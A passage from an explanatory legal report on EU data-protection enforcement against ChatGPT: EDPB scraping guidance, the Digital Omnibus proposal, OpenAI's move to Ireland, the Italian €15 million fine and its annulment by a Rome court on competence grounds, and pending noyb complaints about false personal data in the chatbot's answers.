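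None of the DPC's questions concerned accuracy, and the EDPB left sensitive data out of its analysis. The EDPB's draft guidelines of July 2026 deal with both and go further on scraping. In one example, an organisation that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator and adds no protection against misuse cannot rely on legitimate interest. In another, a developer of a text system uses only freely accessible content that the people concerned have manifestly made public. The developer also respects copyright objections, limits the model's memorisation of training data, discloses its sources and helps people exercise their rights. The EDPB considers that this developer would generally pass the balancing test.

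This is the clearest approval of scraping so far, but it covers a developer with unusually clean data. Much of the information about a person on the web comes from other people. Libeau thought ChatGPT's information about him came from press coverage, which the example does not include.

For sensitive data, the draft draws on a 2019 Court of Justice ruling on search engines. If a developer collects such data only incidentally, and its activity is similar enough to a search engine's, the ban on processing the data may apply only within the developer's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The developer must still filter its sources, delete sensitive data as soon as it finds any, and monitor the model's output. This would relax the rule on data collected in one block, though the EDPB warns against treating it as a general exemption.

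The draft confirms that the accuracy principle applies to a model's output when the developer expects the model to produce personal data. It recommends that developers use reliable sources, record when they scraped the data, and run spot checks before training. These steps would help with outdated or false source material, but would help less with a birth date that the model invents after training on correct text.

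### The Digital Omnibus proposal

The European Commission tried to settle the legal basis through legislation. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that a new Article 88c of the GDPR would make clear that companies may rely on legitimate interest to train, test and validate AI systems. A new Article 9(2)(k) would add an exception for sensitive data that appears incidentally in AI training.

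The proposal met resistance. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, issued a joint opinion in February 2026. Later that month, the Council presidency circulated amendments to the GDPR part for member states to discuss, in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a June commentary from Truth on the Market that favours the Commission's approach, reports that member states followed the regulators' advice to delete another provision, Article 41a. It suggests they also removed or changed the two provisions on AI training.

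The proposed GDPR amendments, including Article 88c, were still not law in June 2026, and the EDPB's July guidelines applied the existing rules. Legislators had separated the Omnibus changes to the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, so that they could postpone deadlines due that August (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). Until an amendment to the GDPR takes effect, national authorities must keep applying the three-part test case by case.

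Article 88c might change less than its supporters hope, even if legislators adopt the Commission's version. It would rely on the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interest, so companies would probably still have to balance their interests against other people's rights. It also would not change the accuracy principle, so the politician whose birth date ChatGPT got wrong would still have the same complaint.

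## Who could decide once OpenAI was established in Ireland

OpenAI formed an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before Italy restricted ChatGPT. The DPC recognised it as the company's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, according to the judgment of the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the Rome court that heard OpenAI's challenge to its Italian fine. From then on the one-stop-shop applied and the DPC was OpenAI's lead authority. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* compares OpenAI with Google, Apple, Meta and TikTok, for which the DPC was already the lead authority.

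Registering a company in Ireland was not enough for OpenAI to change regulator. OpenAI had reported the 20 March bug to the DPC on 23 March, a day before its Irish subsidiary existed, and later cited the subsidiary to justify reporting it there. The Garante replied that an establishment has to be a real operation with a lasting purpose. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher who complained to Poland's authority that August, gave a similar reason for not going to the DPC, saying that the Irish company lacked decision-making powers.

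### The rule for pending cases

The GDPR does not say what happens to an open case when a company sets up in the EU halfway through it. France and Sweden put the question to the EDPB in April 2019, so the CNIL helped to bring about the rule that would later apply to its own investigation of OpenAI. The two authorities asked when an authority's power over a case becomes fixed, and suggested several possible moments:

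- when it receives a complaint or first looks into the matter;
- when it opens an investigation and contacts the company;
- when it starts the formal decision-making procedure;
- when it gives its decision.

The EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019) chose the last option, under which a pending case passes to the authority of the country where the company establishes itself, unless an authority has already taken a final decision. Under either of the first two, the CNIL would have kept the five French complaints, because it had received them and opened its procedure in April 2023.

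After a transfer, the new lead authority can use the evidence that the first one gathered. It must send the first authority a draft decision, and the first authority can object if the case still concerns it. The EDPB also argued that an authority can enforce a decision more easily against a company with an office on its territory.

The EDPB wrote in its opinion that the questions "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature", a sentence that later caused trouble. A continuing infringement is a single act or omission that lasts for some time, and a continuous one is a series of similar acts. The EDPB did not say what happens to an infringement that ended before the company arrived. The task force's May 2024 report did not settle this either. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a footnote in the task force's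 report stated only that authorities should transfer pending cases about continuing or continuous infringements.

### The Italian fine

The Garante had not yet decided its case when the DPC took over as lead authority, but it still fined OpenAI €15 million on 2 November 2024. It reasoned that OpenAI had completed some of the infringements before 15 February 2024, while every national authority was still competent, and that a later move to Ireland could not change that. The Garante kept those parts of the case and left the rest to the DPC.

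| Issue | When the infringement ended, in the Garante's view | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to report the bug to the Garante | 23 March 2023 | Garante |
| No proof of a legal basis for training before launch | 30 March 2023 | Garante |
| Missing or unclear privacy information | 30 March 2023 | Garante |
| No age checks | 30 March 2023 | Garante |
| Media campaign not agreed with the Garante | 15 May 2023 | Garante |
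| Whether legitimate interest was a valid basis for training | Had not ended | DPC |
| False personal data in answers | Had not ended | DPC |

The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen any legal basis before it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, since the first drafts of its assessments dated from 24 February 2023. It did not decide that training on personal data was unlawful. OpenAI argued that the GDPR had begun to apply only once people in the EU discovered the service. The Garante sensibly rejected this, because the test is whether a company intends to offer a service to people in the EU, and OpenAI had put a free chatbot online for the whole world.

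OpenAI also argued that neither Italian law nor the GDPR required it to verify ages. The Garante replied that the lack of an agreed European method did not excuse the company from making a reasonable effort to protect children.

The fine was 1.58 per cent of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023, according to Chiara. The Garante also ordered a six-month information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, a power it had never used before. It considered the failures on legal basis, information and age checks serious. ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy in March 2023, and the training data potentially affected anyone in the country with information about them online. The bug, which exposed at most 440 Italian users, was minor by comparison. The Garante gave OpenAI little credit for the short duration of the main infringements, because the Garante's own emergency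 order had ended them. It treated all the infringements as negligent, not deliberate.

### Why the Rome court annulled the decision

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. Filing the challenge automatically suspended the information campaign. On 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine too, provided that OpenAI supplied a guarantee for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the entire decision on the first ground, competence. It did not consider the other nine, as ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* notes.

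The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma accepted that the Garante had lawfully started formal proceedings in January 2024. But it held that the Garante should have transferred the case to the DPC as soon as OpenAI had a recognised establishment in Ireland. The court treated Opinion 8/2019 as authoritative guidance, although it is not binding law, and found no legal basis for the distinction between completed and continuing infringements.

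The Garante and the court disagreed partly over the word "mainly" in the EDPB's sentence. The Garante read the sentence as limiting the transfer rule to infringements that were still going on. The court read it as a remark about frequency. A company is more likely to move during a long infringement than a short one, but the rule covers both as long as the case is open.

The court also objected on practical grounds. If competence depended on whether an infringement was over, a judge would have to examine the infringement before knowing whether the authority had the power to decide on it. Lawyers often disagree about when an infringement ends, and one case could be split between two authorities, as had happened here.

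The Garante had argued that the law in force at the time of an infringement should govern it. The court answered that only the facts had changed, not the law, because OpenAI now had an EU establishment. It then found that the fine did not fall under any of the exceptions that let a national authority act despite the one-stop-shop. These exceptions cover purely local cases, urgent provisional measures and cases that the lead authority declines to handle.

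The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training, gave people enough information or did enough to protect children. It also did not decide whether the €15 million fine was too high. It ordered each side to bear its own costs, partly because the questions were new.

The day after the ruling, the Garante had not seen the court's reasons and could not say whether it would appeal, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) reports that the full reasons became available on 28 May 2026. It is unclear whether the Garante has since appealed.

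### Changing regulator during a case

The main objection to the ruling, summed up in the title of PPC Land's article, is that if a case can be transferred until the final decision, a company under investigation can choose a regulator it prefers by opening an office in the right country. The EDPB recognized this risk, which lawyers call forum shopping, in 2019. It required companies to prove that a move was real and told authorities to check. These checks should catch an office that exists only on paper, but they don't stop a company from changing regulators by opening a genuine office during an investigation.

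The dates do not show that OpenAI moved to Ireland to escape the Garante's fine. It had created its Irish subsidiary before the Italian ban, and a company with millions of European users has ordinary reasons to open a European office. The Cross-Border Data Forum thinks that pressure from the regulators helped to bring OpenAI to Europe. The timing was still convenient for OpenAI, because the DPC recognised the Irish establishment 20 days after the Garante formally notified the company of the alleged infringements.

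The best reply to the objection is that having one competent authority prevents the conflicting decisions that were possible in 2023. Other authorities can object to its draft decision, and the EDPB can settle the dispute. Denis told a parliamentary inquiry in April 2026 that this procedure had forced lead authorities to change their decisions nine times, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2026). But the procedure starts only once there is a draft decision, so it is of little use while a case is waiting for one.

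Christakis and Monga (2026) argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* that the court explained how the Garante lost its power but not how the DPC could have gained any over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. If the DPC has no such power, nobody can penalise the launch of ChatGPT. They consider the point unsettled enough to go to the EU's Court of Justice.

The GDPR's wording partly supports them. A lead authority handles cross-border processing, which requires an establishment in the EU, and OpenAI had none when it launched ChatGPT. But the EDPB specifically considered companies arriving from outside Europe and wrote that "every pending proceeding" would move with them. The court's reading of the opinion is probably the better one, though it never addressed the difficulty that an EDPB opinion cannot give the DPC a power that the GDPR does not.

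### What happened to the French complaints

It is unclear whether the CNIL transferred the five complaints to Ireland, closed them or kept them. The Rome court observed that other authorities had given up their cases on the same conduct and sent their files to the DPC. It did not name those authorities, but the CNIL may have been one of them.

Opinion 8/2019 suggests that the CNIL should have transferred the complaints to Ireland if it had taken no final decision by 15 February 2024. The Rome court's reading would have applied this to all five. The Garante's reading would probably have let the CNIL keep Vilain's complaint about sign-up, because OpenAI had added links to its privacy policy by the end of April 2023. Most of the substance of Libeau's complaint about training data and Bothorel's about false answers would still have gone to Ireland, because those complaints resemble the two issues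 that the Garante considered unfinished.

The CNIL would still have had duties after a transfer. Under Article 60 of the GDPR, the authority that received a complaint informs the complainant of the lead authority's decision. If the complaint is rejected, the receiving authority adopts that decision itself, so the complainant can challenge it in a local court. The CNIL has to keep the five complainants informed, so they may well know what happened to their cases.

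At the April 2026 hearing, Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked Denis how much people learn about their complaints once the CNIL has sent them to Ireland. Chatelain said witnesses had described long, complex procedures and difficulty getting information. Denis replied that the Irish authority had been slow to start in the GDPR's early years and described several joint successes, including a €530 million Irish fine against TikTok, but did not say what complainants are told. The Assemblée nationale lists Éric Bothorel among the members present, but the record of the hearing contains no question from him and no mention of ChatGPT or OpenAI.

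Denis also said that, across all its work, the CNIL carried out 323 inspections in 2025, about half of them prompted by complaints, and took 260 corrective measures, including 84 sanctions. The CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2024* has a chapter on AI, with a section on reconciling generative AI with the GDPR.

The complaints to the CNIL did not lead to a published penalty. By March 2026, no authority except the Garante had published a final enforcement decision about ChatGPT's launch period, according to an article from the Cross-Border Data Forum. Its author recalls a call shortly after the Italian fine in which an official from another country's authority said its own decision on OpenAI was ready and would appear imminently. That decision never appeared, and the author does not name the country.

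### Complaints before the Irish authority

The privacy group noyb filed a similar complaint in Austria, about Max Schrems's date of birth, in April 2024, two months after OpenAI's move. That September, the Austrian authority concluded that it could not decide the case alone. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the DPC passed the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units in January 2025. The case was still pending 19 months after noyb filed it.

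A second noyb complaint concerns a much more harmful error. A Norwegian user asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, and it replied that he had murdered two of his children. Agence Europe's *European NGO NOYB files complaint targeting ChatGPT for its defamatory results* describes how the false story included true details, including the city where he was born. On 20 March 2025 noyb complained to Norway's authority, which applies the GDPR although Norway is outside the EU. noyb asked it to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model. By the end of June the DPC was in charge of this case too, and ten months after filing, noyb still listed it as pending.

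At least one complaint against OpenAI has ended. A person in the Netherlands complained to the Dutch authority, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) handled the case as lead authority. The DPC's *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2026) states that the parties settled and that the complaint was therefore withdrawn under Irish law. A settlement can give complainants what they want much sooner than a formal decision, but it doesn't establish whether OpenAI broke the law, so it is of little help to others with similar complaints.

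The DPC has moved faster against other AI developers. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train models on Europeans' public posts, and the pause lasted almost a year. That August it asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using such posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both cases concerned current or planned training, which a regulator can still halt. The questions the DPC inherited about OpenAI, including the Garante's file on accuracy, concerned models that people were already using.

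The EDPB widened the task force's remit beyond ChatGPT in February 2025. The Garante had just restricted DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot whose developer has no EU establishment, and about a dozen authorities have since been investigating it in parallel. They are in the same position as the CNIL and the Garante were with OpenAI in 2023. Christakis and Monga point out that, on the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all these national cases by opening a recognised EU office before the authorities decide.
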